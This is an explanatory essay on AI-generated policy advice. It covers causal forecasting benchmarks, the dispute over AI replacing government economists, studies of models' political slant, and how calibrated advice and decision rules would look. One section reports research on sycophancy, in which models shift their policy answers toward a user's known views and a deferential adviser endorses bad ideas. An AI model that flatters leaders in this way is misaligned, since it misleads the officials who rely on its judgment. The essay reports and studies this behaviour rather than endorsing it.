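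The two forecasts are equal when a lottery makes the decision, which is why the trials of job training did not have this problem. If a lottery imposed a pause in 1.5% of the invented futures, the pauses would fall in 90 of the 6,000 futures with a shock and 1,410 of the 94,000 without one. About 111 of those 1,500 futures, or 7.4%, would have a disaster, the same as the causal forecast.

Forecasters would not need to see many draws, as long as they believed the draw was random. A government could promise to decide one bill in a thousand by lottery and ask for forecasts that apply only if the lottery is used. But a legislature is very unlikely to let a lottery decide whether to halt an industry.

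*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an earlier post about the risk of a nuclear attack under different presidents, suggests that the government instead bind itself in advance to choose whichever option the market favours. A shock could then no longer push politicians directly towards one option, but it could still affect the choice if some traders heard about it and moved the price.

### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

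Liptay's own remedy is to narrow the question. He calls the result a *decision forecast* and says that it needs four conditions:

1. One specific person is deciding. With a committee, a forecaster starts to think about what would lead its members to agree.
2. That person supplies the relevant context.
3. The decision comes soon. Otherwise the forecaster must also predict how the world will change before it is made.
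4. The decision is hard to reverse. If it is easy to reverse, a "no" this month may become a "yes" next month.

The AI system then gets extra instructions to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, forecast each option as a separate hypothetical, and count all later consequences, including other people's reactions. FutureSearch's *Decision*, a guide for users, adds that the forecast should rest on mechanisms and never on what the choice would reveal about the world. Users can replace these assumptions with their own. For example, someone planning an anonymous donation should say so, because a public one may attract other donors.

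Liptay says the approach rests on practice, not theory. People give causal advice in conversation without drawing causal diagrams, so he thinks an AI forecaster should be able to as well. That is plausible, but his evidence is that the system's reasoning looks sound to him. FutureSearch also cites its forecaster's track record, but that record comes from ordinary forecasting questions.

In September 2026, Liptay tried the method on a decision that meets only some of the conditions. *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* takes up another of Hanson's ideas, a market on whether a company should dismiss its chief executive. A board can keep its chief executive today and dismiss them next month, and it knows things that outsiders don't. For eight large companies, the AI system forecast earnings per share three years ahead, both if the board kept the chief executive and if it replaced them. The median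 forecast was lower under replacement at all eight companies, but the difference at Tesla was only two cents. At the other seven, the gap was 5% to 12% of the width of the forecast range.

Liptay reran the same questions, and seven of the eight gaps were within 30 cents of their first values. He says this consistency builds trust in the system's recommendations, but a forecaster with a fixed bias against dismissals would be equally consistent.

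The wording of the question also mattered. For the software company Intuit, the system forecast earnings of $24.83 a share if the board kept its chief executive and $23.00 if it did not, an effect of $1.83. An ordinary forecast that never mentioned the decision gave $26.80. Mentioning the decision, or chance variation between runs, therefore shifted the forecast from $26.80 to $24.83, a change of $1.97, which is larger than the estimated effect of the decision. Some of that error may cancel out when the two options are compared. In an earlier exercise, which specified that boards appointed a named successor within weeks, the forecasts showed gains at several companies. That is a different decision, but a board that asked only about "replacing the CEO" might not realise how much the forecast depends on such details.

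Nobody can score these forecasts until August 2029, and even then each company will have followed only one of the two options.

### Which conditions legislation meets

Liptay says that decision forecasts did not solve the problem in the pause example. Legislation fails most of his four conditions for the method, while the grants he designed it for meet them all.

| Condition | A private grant | A pause passed by Congress |
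|---|---|---|
| One specific decider | Yes | No, it normally takes both chambers and the president |
| Decider supplies the context | Yes, in the application | Partly: the bill is public, but AI companies know things that legislators don't |
| Decision comes soon | Yes, in this funding round | Only shortly before a final vote |
| Hard to unmake | Yes, once the money has gone | No, Congress can repeal a pause, or reject one now and pass it later |

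The policymaker in Liptay's example controls only her own support. If her support raised the chance of a pause from 1.5% to 2.5%, whether or not a shock occurred, it would lower the risk of disaster in the first invented model by about 0.01 percentage points. The 1.2-point reduction is the effect of the pause itself, which only Congress and the president together can enact.

Other government decisions are more like a grant. A minister who is about to sell a public building meets all four conditions if the sale is final and she shares what she knows. One president made most of the 2025 tariff decisions, and made them quickly, but he also changed the tariffs dozens of times.

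A legislator could instead write the missing conditions into the question, and ask what would happen if a two-year pause began tomorrow for reasons unrelated to any AI incident, and nobody could repeal it. Liptay warns that this kind of framing is easy to get wrong. The new question also leaves other conditions unspecified, such as whether China pauses too. Still, it is far better than the original because it is at least about the effect of a pause.

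### Tests of AI systems

The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions. According to Alexander, when the institute tested conditional questions around late 2025, the models of the time did significantly worse, as if they did not fully understand the concept. Opus 5's answer about the pause shows no such confusion, though it is only one answer. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they would not guess whether it was ahead of the average smart person. They expected better measurements within a few months.

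The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight. Unlike history, a game can be replayed, so researchers save a game, change one thing in a copy and let the computer play on. They can then compare a forecast with what happens in the changed game.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) ran two small pilots that they call demonstrations. One turned a civilisation into a republic, and the other gave it 500 gold. All nine models in the comparison did better, on average, by taking the change into account than by keeping their original forecasts. Their forecasts could still be poor, though. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, the switch to a republic led to a Brier score of 0.360, worse than if it had always forecast 50%. A fake change with no content hardly affected its score (0.165, against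 0.169 without it).

A larger test followed in October. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, gave eleven language models the recent history of Freeciv games and told them about a change, such as the destruction of a city or a more aggressive ruler. The models had to forecast quantities such as population with and without the change. For the size of the effects, the score is

1 − (sum of errors) / (sum of true effects),

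ignoring plus and minus signs in both sums. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and someone who always predicts no effect scores 0. Suppose a change adds 10 units in one game and 20 in another, and a model predicts 30 and 5. It has the direction right both times, but its errors add up to 35, so it scores 1 − 35/30 = −0.17.

The actual results looked much like that. The table shows three of the eleven models, plus a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra help. In the first column, 0 means no better than extending the recent trend.

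| | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect correct | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | +0.13 |

Ten of the eleven models predicted the direction of the effect better than a coin toss, but all eleven predicted its size less accurately than a forecaster who ignored the change. Chance differences between the two copies of a game do not explain this, because predicting no effect would still have scored 0. The models moved their forecasts too much, and most moved them about as much for placebo changes, which were too small or irrelevant to matter, as for real ones. GLM-5.3 made the best ordinary forecasts but was among the weaker models on direction, so a good forecasting record is an unreliable guide to skill at predicting effects.

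The manual explained the rules of the game and described patterns from 447 other games. With it, one of the worst scores on size became positive, which suggests the models had mainly lacked knowledge of how the game works. A pause on AI training has no rulebook and no earlier cases to draw patterns from.

Newer models may do better. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took only a tenth of the test, at medium effort, and the eleven models tested did not include GPT-6 Astra, the best forecaster of trial results in Vivalt's study. Freeciv is a limited stand-in for politics because its civilisations follow fixed rules, while AI companies and foreign governments would look for ways around a pause. Li and colleagues say that doing well on their test does not validate policy advice for human societies.

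Neither test yet checks whether a model can distinguish what follows a policy from what the policy causes, which is the difficulty in the pause example. The models knew that someone had changed the game from outside, so they had no reason to treat the change as a sign of something else. A direct test would ask how rich civilisations become when they choose to be republics, and how rich they become when a researcher turns them into republics. Civilisations that choose the switch may already be doing well, so the answers should differ, and a good forecaster would know by how much. Lee and colleagues describe how to collect cases of civilisations choosing the switch from a large number of games, but their published data do not include any.

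Until someone runs such a test, buyers should be careful with any tool that offers to answer "what if" questions. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) presents a system that predicts how prediction markets will move after a hypothetical event, which it calls an interventional "what-if" engine. The paper also cautions that the differences the system measures are conditional, not counterfactual. A legislator who asked it about a pause could therefore mistake a prediction of what follows the pause for a prediction of the pause's effect.

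## AI in place of government economists: the dispute of October 2026

Besides forecasting, government economists track new data, write memos and tell politicians which ideas are bad. In October 2026 a former White House adviser said that AI systems could now do much of this work, and many of his old colleagues disagreed.

The adviser was Jason Furman, now at Harvard, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) under President Obama. The council works like a small in-house think tank for the president. Irwin (2026) reported in *AI economic research is getting really good* that if Furman had to choose between today's AI systems and 20 staff who had PhDs or were working toward them, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Furman added that the council would still need people to attend meetings and talk to the press and Congress.

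Furman restated the claim a week later in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026). About 35 people worked at the CEA when he ran it, and he thinks ten people with AI could now do most of what they did. As a junior staff member there in the 1990s, he tracked data and drafted memos and reports. He believes AI could do 95% of that job if senior economists directed it. He considers the chair's job safer because it consists mostly of meetings, briefings and speeches. For the same reason, he thinks junior staff at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions, are probably safer than senior economists at the CEA.

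### What Furman built

Furman's evidence is a website called Econvitals, which he made in his spare time with some research assistants and a lot of help from Claude. It tracks economic data, emails out summaries of new research and scores how strongly each Federal Reserve official favours higher interest rates. Banks and consultancies have long sold this kind of analysis. The site also has a simulator for the whole economy. Chinn (2026) says in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom's Impact* that the simulator is based on FRB/US, a model of the American economy built by Federal Reserve economists. The quality of its predictions is therefore limited by that model, however well Claude wrote the software.

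A second system, Paperwright, writes economics papers. A user types in a topic, and Claude chooses a question, gathers data, writes an analysis plan before seeing results, runs the analysis and drafts the paper. Simulated referees then review the draft, and the system checks every number and quotation against its source. On 18 November Furman gave it one sentence about the UK minimum wage, and within three hours it had produced 90 pages (*AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch, with Jason Furman*, 2026).

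Furman's *AI-Generated Economics Papers* presents five examples, with a warning that nobody has verified them. One examines whether electricity prices rise after a county gets its first data centre. It covers 182 American counties and finds that household prices changed by about −0.4%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. A more cautious calculation rules out only changes outside roughly −5% to +4.5%. The result is useful and appropriately modest. But the request that produced it, about 200 words long, named the data source, two statistical methods and the kind of theory to include, so whoever wrote it already knew a lot of economics.

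Furman says that AI output checked by fact-checking agents is more reliable on facts than any human's. But accurate facts don't guarantee a correct estimate. Both sides of the dispute over California's fast-food minimum wage used accurate payroll data but disagreed about what would have happened without the law.

Cheap analysis could help with that problem, because a government could have Paperwright repeat a study with a hundred reasonable choices of method and report how much the answer varies. But a lobby group could also run the study a hundred times and publish the version it liked best. Furman's interviewer, Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, asks how anyone will decide which studies to believe when every side can produce a competent-looking one overnight.

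### The replies

Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, collected responses from other economists. Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, said that busy people in the White House want more than a standard analysis of the latest jobs report, including how it fits their agenda and the president's trip to Iowa that day. He thinks AI is bad at "reading-the-room" and probably always will be, though he says he is far from an AI expert. His point is about making advice useful to politicians, which is a different skill from giving correct advice.

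Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist who once worked for Furman, asked where senior advisers will come from if nobody hires junior ones. Furman's staff went on to found the Budget Lab at Yale and to run economic policy at the Treasury. Anna Wong, Bloomberg's chief US economist, likes being able to work without depending on anyone, but she worries that too few young people will become experts and that AI will then produce the ideas instead.

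Sahm made a different argument in a Bloomberg column, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026). She thinks the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who was on the council's staff in the 1960s, used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo there opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Many staff economists are on loan from universities or the Fed, so they have less to lose by saying no than political appointees do. She thinks AI models often fail to object.

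She also described a project that began when President Obama asked why, seven years into a recovery, nearly half of Americans could not find $400 in an emergency without borrowing or selling something. Nobody had a good answer, and the team needed several memos and many discussions to work towards one. Sahm thinks AI would have sped up the data work but would not have written a better answer.

Casey Mulligan, chief economist at the US health department, built AI tools at two federal offices and found that the offices needed more economists afterwards, because faster research increased demand for it. Demand has to grow a lot for this to happen. If AI cuts the time needed for a memo by 60%, an office must produce two and a half times as many memos to need the same number of economists. Mulligan's experience is compatible with Furman's claim that fewer people could do the old amount of work.

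### Analysing, predicting and recommending

Much of the disagreement comes from failing to separate three things an adviser may do: analyse data, predict what a policy will do, and recommend one. Nearly all of Furman's evidence is about analysis. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) is also about analysis, and Mulligan's tools did research too. None of this tests whether an AI system can predict the effect of a policy that nobody has tried.

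The best evidence on prediction is Vivalt's test, in which GPT-6 Astra forecast the results of new trials better than simple rules did. She did not compare it with economists. *EconCausal* (2025), a set of questions drawn from economics papers, compares models with economists, but on a very small scale. On one task, three economists answered ten questions each and gave seven right answers out of 30 (23.3%), while leading commercial models scored 50.3%. The papers may also have been in the models' training data.

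Neither side offered much beyond experience to support its claims about recommendations. Arrow's memo is a good example of a person stopping a bad idea, but it doesn't show how often staff economists do so, or how often an AI system would.

AI may be weaker at recommending policies than at analysing them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics and programming problems that a computer can mark, but nobody can mark a recommendation on tax policy that way. However, the rejected papers were about AI, and Furman's examples suggest that routine economics is closer to the easily checked tasks.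 The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### Agreement with economists

One way to test an AI system's policy opinions is to compare them with experts' opinions. The Clark Center, at the University of Chicago, regularly asks prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) put 885 of these statements to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, give a short reason and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

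| Answer | Economists | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | not offered |
| Average confidence | 5.8 | 7.5 |

The best model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, gave the economists' most common answer 65% of the time, and the worst, Grok 4.1, did so 45% of the time. By comparison, a program that always answered "Agree" would give the same answer as 41% of the economists who expressed an opinion (33.3 out of 82.1). It would probably match the *most common* answer more often than that, so Grok 4.1 may have done no better. Most of the models' misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was within one step of the most common answer 97% of the time.

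The models were less accurate where economists disagreed with one another. This is partly a flaw in the test, because when 40% of economists agree and 35% are uncertain, a model that answers "Uncertain" has hardly made a mistake. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, which is more worrying. Grok 4.1 had the lowest match rate but an average confidence of 8.4. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI reported lower confidence, though still higher than the economists'. Gürdal and Torul did not switch on the optional reasoning modes, which might have helped.

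A high match rate would show that a model knows what economists think, but economists can be wrong together, as the IMF's forecasters and others were about spending cuts after 2010.

### Rewording the question

An adviser's recommendation shouldn't depend on trivial changes in wording. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how much wording affects models' answers to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. The researchers gave several models the official questionnaire and a paraphrased version in English, Spanish and French. Each model's answers to the two versions had a correlation between 0.79 and 0.97.

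These correlations are high, but small changes can add up. Changing the language moved GPT-3.5's position on the economic axis by 2.1 points with the official wording but by only 0.03 with the paraphrased wording, so results from either version would have been misleading about the other.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) used material closer to real policy. It had models vote for or against motions from parliaments, including those of the Netherlands and Norway, and then reworded the instructions. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The models' overall political positions stayed much the same. Earlier studies reviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) also found that larger models were more consistent, though all models remained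 sensitive to factors such as the order of the answer options.

A stable average is enough for a researcher who wants to know whether a model leans left or right. But a minister usually asks about one bill, so whether the model changes its answer on that bill matters more to her than the average. Nearly all of these tests asked models to choose quickly, without research. A model that reads the evidence first may well answer more consistently.

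### Political slant

Questionnaires and parliamentary votes mix a model's predictions with its priorities. A model may oppose a tax cut because it predicts little growth from it or because it gives more weight to inequality than to growth. Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, separated the two by telling models what each policy would do. He invented 640 scenarios covering fiscal stimulus, interest rates, trade, taxation and regulation. Each stated whether growth, unemployment, inflation and four other outcomes would be high or low. GPT-4o mini rated each policy 100 times on a scale from 0 (reject) to 100 (adopt).

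The scenarios covered every combination of outcomes, so Chupilkin could estimate how many points each outcome added or subtracted. He repeated the stimulus scenarios with four more models, three of which are in the table.

| Outcome is high instead of low | GPT-4o mini, all policies | GPT-4o, stimulus | Claude Sonnet 3.5, stimulus | Gemini 2.0 Flash, stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 | −36.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |
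| Inequality | −14.3 | −16.3 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 | −22.6 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| Financial risk | −12.7 | −15.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
| Public debt | −9.0 | −17.7 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
| Inflation | −7.1 | −6.9 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| Growth | +2.9 | +6.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |

Suppose two otherwise identical policies have different effects: the first brings high growth and high inequality, and the second brings low growth and low inequality. GPT-4o mini would rate the second 11.4 points higher on average (14.3 − 2.9). The ratings depend on welfare weights that someone who saw only the ratings would not know.

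Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left on economic policy. The exact ranking depends on the sizes he chose for each difference. He set the growth effect at either 0.5 or 2 extra percentage points, and the inequality effect at either a fall or a rise of 2 points on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. A bigger difference in growth might have moved the ratings more, but 1.5 points is already a lot for one policy to deliver, and it had surprisingly little effect on GPT-4o mini's ratings. All these models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may have different priorities.

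Gürdal and Torul seem to have found the opposite. When they compared the reasons each model gave with sample justifications for each answer, 13 of the 15 models were closer to market-oriented economists than to those who favour more intervention. Both results could be right. Many of the panel's statements are about what policies do, whereas Chupilkin told the models what each policy would do and asked them to judge it. A model's answers could match free-market economists' view that a tariff raises prices and still give more weight to unemployment than to growth, and a single left-right score would not show both.

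### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies have published rules for how their models should handle political questions. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to take an objective point of view by default and describe the main positions fairly where people disagree. Under the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on political questions and generally avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do.

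Anthropic measures political slant with pairs of requests from opposing sides, such as one for an essay supporting a policy and one for an essay against it. A model then judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. In November 2025 the company reported a test with 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94% of the time. A Claude model did the grading, so the test could miss any bias that the grader shares.

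Such a test is suitable for a chatbot that helps the public write essays. It would not detect the slant that Chupilkin measured, because a model can argue equally well for both sides and still give growth almost no weight when a minister asks for a rating. The rules also leave a gap for government work, because a minister who asks for a recommendation has invited an opinion, and the model cannot rank the options without some set of weights.

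### Deference to the user

Sahm's worry that AI rarely objects to bad ideas is partly testable. Researchers call a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear *sycophancy*. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) collected two weeks of conversations with AI from 38 people. The researchers asked models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and a version of Claude, to suggest a policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics. The participants rated how closely the answers matched their own political views. Giving a model a participant's earlier conversations brought its answers closer to that participant's views only when the model could correctly infer those views from the conversations.

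*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests 13 models on topics such as diplomacy and the economy, and examines separately how users' identities and opinions affect sycophancy. An AI adviser to a president would have both kinds of information before the first question, because a president's views are public. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist, warns in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?* (2026) that AI may amplify leaders' biases, "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis".

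Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a minister's ideas are good. A candid adviser endorses 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, so an idea it endorses has a 75% chance of being good. A deferential adviser endorses 95% of the good ideas and 80% of the bad ones. Its endorsement raises the chance only from 50% to 54%, so it is almost worthless. Its rare objections are still useful, because an idea it rejects has an 80% chance of being bad.

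Human staff also flatter politicians, but Sahm argues that economists on loan can be frank without risking their careers. An AI system has no career to protect, but its training may have rewarded it for pleasing people. Sahm may be right, but no study has yet compared how often AI systems and staff economists tell a leader that a favourite idea is bad.

### Government tools and what their evaluations measured

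Governments already use AI in policy work, mostly for tasks other than recommending policies. A UK government team built Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to consultations into themes. In 2025 it processed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and the evaluation measured how closely its sorting matched that of officials. In late 2024 the UK government also gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who said it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence in its own Copilot trial that the time saved made its staff more productive. None of these evaluations measured whether any policy turned out better.

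Researchers have come closer to testing advice itself. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on real bills from the Romanian Senate by comparing their reasoning with the official memoranda that explain the bills. This comparison rewards a model for matching the reasoning of a bill's authors, so a model could lose marks for correcting a memorandum that is wrong about what the bill will do.

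RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small pilot in which a model drafted a strategy against violent crime, collected criticism from simulated stakeholders and revised the draft several times. The final draft was more detailed and better grounded in evidence than one produced from a single request. RAND still considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion.

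*Economic World Model* (2026) scored a DeepSeek model's policy choices by their simulated consequences. The model set taxes and pension rules to raise GDP, and it did better when it could first try out its ideas in a simulated economy. Because the scores also came from a simulation, the model was in effect practising on the test used to score it. In most of the tests, the researchers also told it to pursue GDP, so it did not have to decide how to weigh GDP against other goals.

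None of these studies or evaluations scored an AI system's policy recommendations against what happened after a government adopted or rejected them.

### Better than the advice officials get now

AI advice is worth having if it improves on what officials would otherwise rely on, which can be poor. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls that more than once she saw four men from the same school make policy overnight in Downing Street, over pizza and beer, for an announcement the next morning.

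Her main example is Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion reform of the probation service in England and Wales that began in 2014. The government hired 21 private companies to supervise lower-risk offenders and based their pay partly on results, without running a pilot first. But data on reoffending take two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The justice ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits. The share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but those who reoffended committed 22% more offences each, and ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

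An adviser could see the flaw without forecasting crime rates, just by asking when the data would arrive and whose work they would measure. A current AI system could probably raise both questions within minutes, and an official could consult it at any hour. This is a good argument for giving every policy team access to one.

The probation reform is a weaker argument for replacing economists. Probation staff had objected to it, and a parliamentary committee warned in 2016 that the payment model could not work. Ministers had good advice and did not follow it, and they could ignore an AI system just as easily. Furman's proposal also faces a harder comparison than the meeting in Downing Street, because the AI systems would replace trained economists, some of whom would have asked the same questions.

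A government could find out which approach works best by randomly assigning some policy questions to teams of economists, some to a few economists with AI, and some to officials with neither. Each group would record what it expects every option to do. The results would take years, but analysts could score the forecasts for the options the government later tested. They could also count how many serious flaws each group had pointed out in advance.

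## What calibrated policy advice from an AI system would contain

Analysts can score a forecast only if it states how large an effect will be and how sure the forecaster is. Governments often publish the estimate without the uncertainty. In March 2010 the CBO told Congress that President Obama's health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, in a 25-page letter that gave no range for that figure. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former CBO director, changed some of the assumptions and concluded, also without giving a range, that the reform would raise deficits by $562 billion.

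The economist Charles Manski (2011), in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude*, calls such figures *incredible certitude* because they are exact predictions that rest on assumptions few people would defend. He objects to the assumptions, not to either side's arithmetic. Data about the past cannot show how people will behave under a law that does not exist yet, so analysts have to make assumptions. Stronger assumptions give a more exact answer that deserves less belief, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. The CBO gave a range for the reform's second decade but a single figure for the first, although the first was uncertain too.

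### Four numbers and six answers

Research on the death penalty shows how much conclusions can depend on assumptions. No American state could legally use the death penalty in 1975. By 1977 the Supreme Court had allowed it again, and 32 states, with 70% of the population, had laws permitting it. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Manski and Pepper, 2011) starts from four homicide rates per 100,000 people.

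| | 1975 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| States with a death-penalty law in 1977 | 10.3 | 9.7 |
| Other states | 8.0 | 6.9 |

They then estimate how much such a law changes the national homicide rate.

| Assumption | Effect of the law |
|---|---|
| Under the same law, both groups of states would have had the same rate in 1977 | +2.8 |
| Without the law, rates would have stayed at their 1975 level, and the law has the same effect everywhere | −0.6 |
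| Without the law, both groups' rates would have changed equally, and the law has the same effect everywhere | +0.5 |
| As in the row above, but the effect may differ between the two groups | −1.9 to +8.3 |
| The average effect was the same in both years, and the average rates nobody observed were between 2 and 15 | −5.2 to +5.4 |
| The average rates nobody observed were between 0 and 35 | −19.8 to +15.2 |

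If every state had had the law in 1977, the average rate would have been 0.7 × 9.7 plus 0.3 times a number between 0 and 35, which gives 6.8 to 17.3. If no state had had it, the same reasoning gives 2.1 to 26.6. The effect, shown in the last row, is therefore between 6.8 − 26.6 = −19.8 and 17.3 − 2.1 = +15.2.

The three exact answers differ even on whether the law raises or lowers the homicide rate. An adviser who reported only one would be presenting a choice of assumption as a finding.

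The widest range is too cautious, though, because no large group of states would have had a homicide rate of zero. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) call anyone who disregards credible information a "nihilist" and treat this as the opposite mistake to incredible certitude. In a May 2024 election poll, 54.4% of those who answered supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. With no assumption about the rest, his support could have been from 0.7% to 99.4%. A useful range needs evidence about how much people who don't answer differ from those who do.

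Dominitz and Manski doubt that current AI will be better than people at finding credible assumptions of this kind, because neither more data of the same sort nor faster computers can reveal outcomes that nobody observed. They looked mainly at how machine-learning researchers fill gaps in data, usually by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. Vivalt's test gives some reason to be more hopeful, since a system's good record on similar questions can justify a narrower range than the data alone would allow.

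### A model advice note

Suppose an American state has $13 million, and its labour secretary asks an AI system whether to spend it on 1,000 more places in the state's training courses for unemployed adults. The table shows a more useful answer than "Yes, because training raises employment and earnings." The cost of $13,000 a place and the gain of $1,000 a year come from the pooled American trials, while the interval and the local details are invented.

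| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not add the places yet. Spend part of the money on a randomised pilot of a sector programme. |
| Forecast | Each extra place raises earnings by $1,000 a year (80% interval: $200 to $1,800). |
| Studies behind it | 56 randomised American trials. Few followed people for long. |
| Match with this state | Courses and applicants are similar. But a large local factory is about to close, so trainees will face more competition for jobs than in most of the trials. |
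| Effects not measured | Jobs that trainees take from other applicants, trainees' health, and effects on their children. |
| Weights | The recommendation counts a dollar equally whoever gets it, and assumes that the gain lasts ten years. It flips if a dollar to a trainee counts more than twice as much as a dollar to a taxpayer. |
| What would change the advice | Tax records showing that past trainees' gains lasted 17 years or more, or a provider that charges less than $8,500 a place for the same results. |
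| Forecast to score | If the state fills the places by lottery, trainees will earn $200 to $1,800 more than unsuccessful applicants in the third year (80% confidence). |

The weight comes from a short calculation. Suppose that taxes and lower benefit payments return half of every extra dollar of earnings to the government. If a place costs *C* and the extra earnings are worth *G* in total, trainees gain *G*/2 and taxpayers lose *C* − *G*/2. The place is then worth its cost if the weight on trainees' dollars is more than

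2*C*/*G* − 1.

With a discount rate of 3%, the weight at which the recommendation flips is as follows.

| Gain lasts | Gain of $200 a year | Gain of $1,000 a year | Gain of $1,800 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 27 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 years | 14 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 17 years | 8.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If a secretary gives trainees' dollars a weight of 3, accepts the central forecast and assumes the gain will last ten years, she should reject the recommendation and add the places. If she thinks the gain will last only five years, she should not add them. The one-line answer would not show her that the decision depends on the weight and the duration. It would also be almost impossible to prove wrong, because it would be true that training "raises earnings" even if it added only $50 a year.

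The interval is useful only if the system's earlier intervals contained the true result about as often as they were supposed to, as most models' did in Vivalt's test. The forecast to be scored specifies a lottery for training places so that the result reflects the effect of the training, not of the layoffs that often lead states to expand it.

### Choosing when nobody is sure

The sector programme in the note could be much better than the existing courses or a complete waste. Suppose a copy of a successful programme costs $10,000 a place and either raises earnings by $4,000 a year for ten years or does nothing. If every dollar counts equally, each place yields a net gain of about $24,000 or a net loss of $10,000.

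| | Copy works | Copy fails | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | +$24,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | $10,000 |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | $24,000 |

Reasonable decision rules give different answers here. *Maximin* picks the option with the best worst result, so the state should not launch. *Minimax regret* picks the option with the smallest worst possible shortfall from the best available choice. That shortfall is $10,000 a place for launching and $24,000 for not launching, so the state should launch. A decision maker who is willing to state probabilities can compare averages. If the copy has a 30% chance of working, launching gains an average of $200 a place, but at 25% it loses an average of $1,500. Dominitz and Manski stress that there is no consensus on which rule is best, so an adviser should state which one the recommendation uses.

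Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, propose a rule for a government that has estimates of several programmes, some much more precise than others. It chooses the mix of programmes with the highest guaranteed floor, which is

estimated value − *k* × standard error.

The multiplier *k* is large enough to give, say, 95% confidence that the true value of the chosen mix is above its floor. The paper applies the rule to eight American programmes for adults, measuring value as the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending.

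| Choice | Estimated value | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate: intensive support to help people into work | 1.39 | −2.06 |
| Highest floor: 97% public health insurance for single adults, 3% job training | 1.17 | 1.04 |

The government gives up 22 cents of estimated benefit per dollar in exchange for near-certainty that the programmes are worth more than they cost. The figures imply that *k* is about 3.1, compared with 1.64 for a single programme chosen in advance. It is larger because the guarantee has to hold for whichever mix the government chooses, which corrects for the fact that the top pick tends to do worse than estimated.

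The guarantee covers only sampling error, as Chernozhukov and colleagues point out. Their list of programmes for young people includes Year Up, with an estimated value of 0.43 and a standard error of 0.03. Nobody knows Year Up's lifetime value to within a few cents per dollar, because its effect on earnings varied widely between sites and no study has tracked the trainees over their whole careers. A floor that allowed for this uncertainty would be lower. The rule also puts new programmes at a disadvantage, because a programme with little evidence has a low floor and gets no money, so it may never produce the evidence that would raise its floor.

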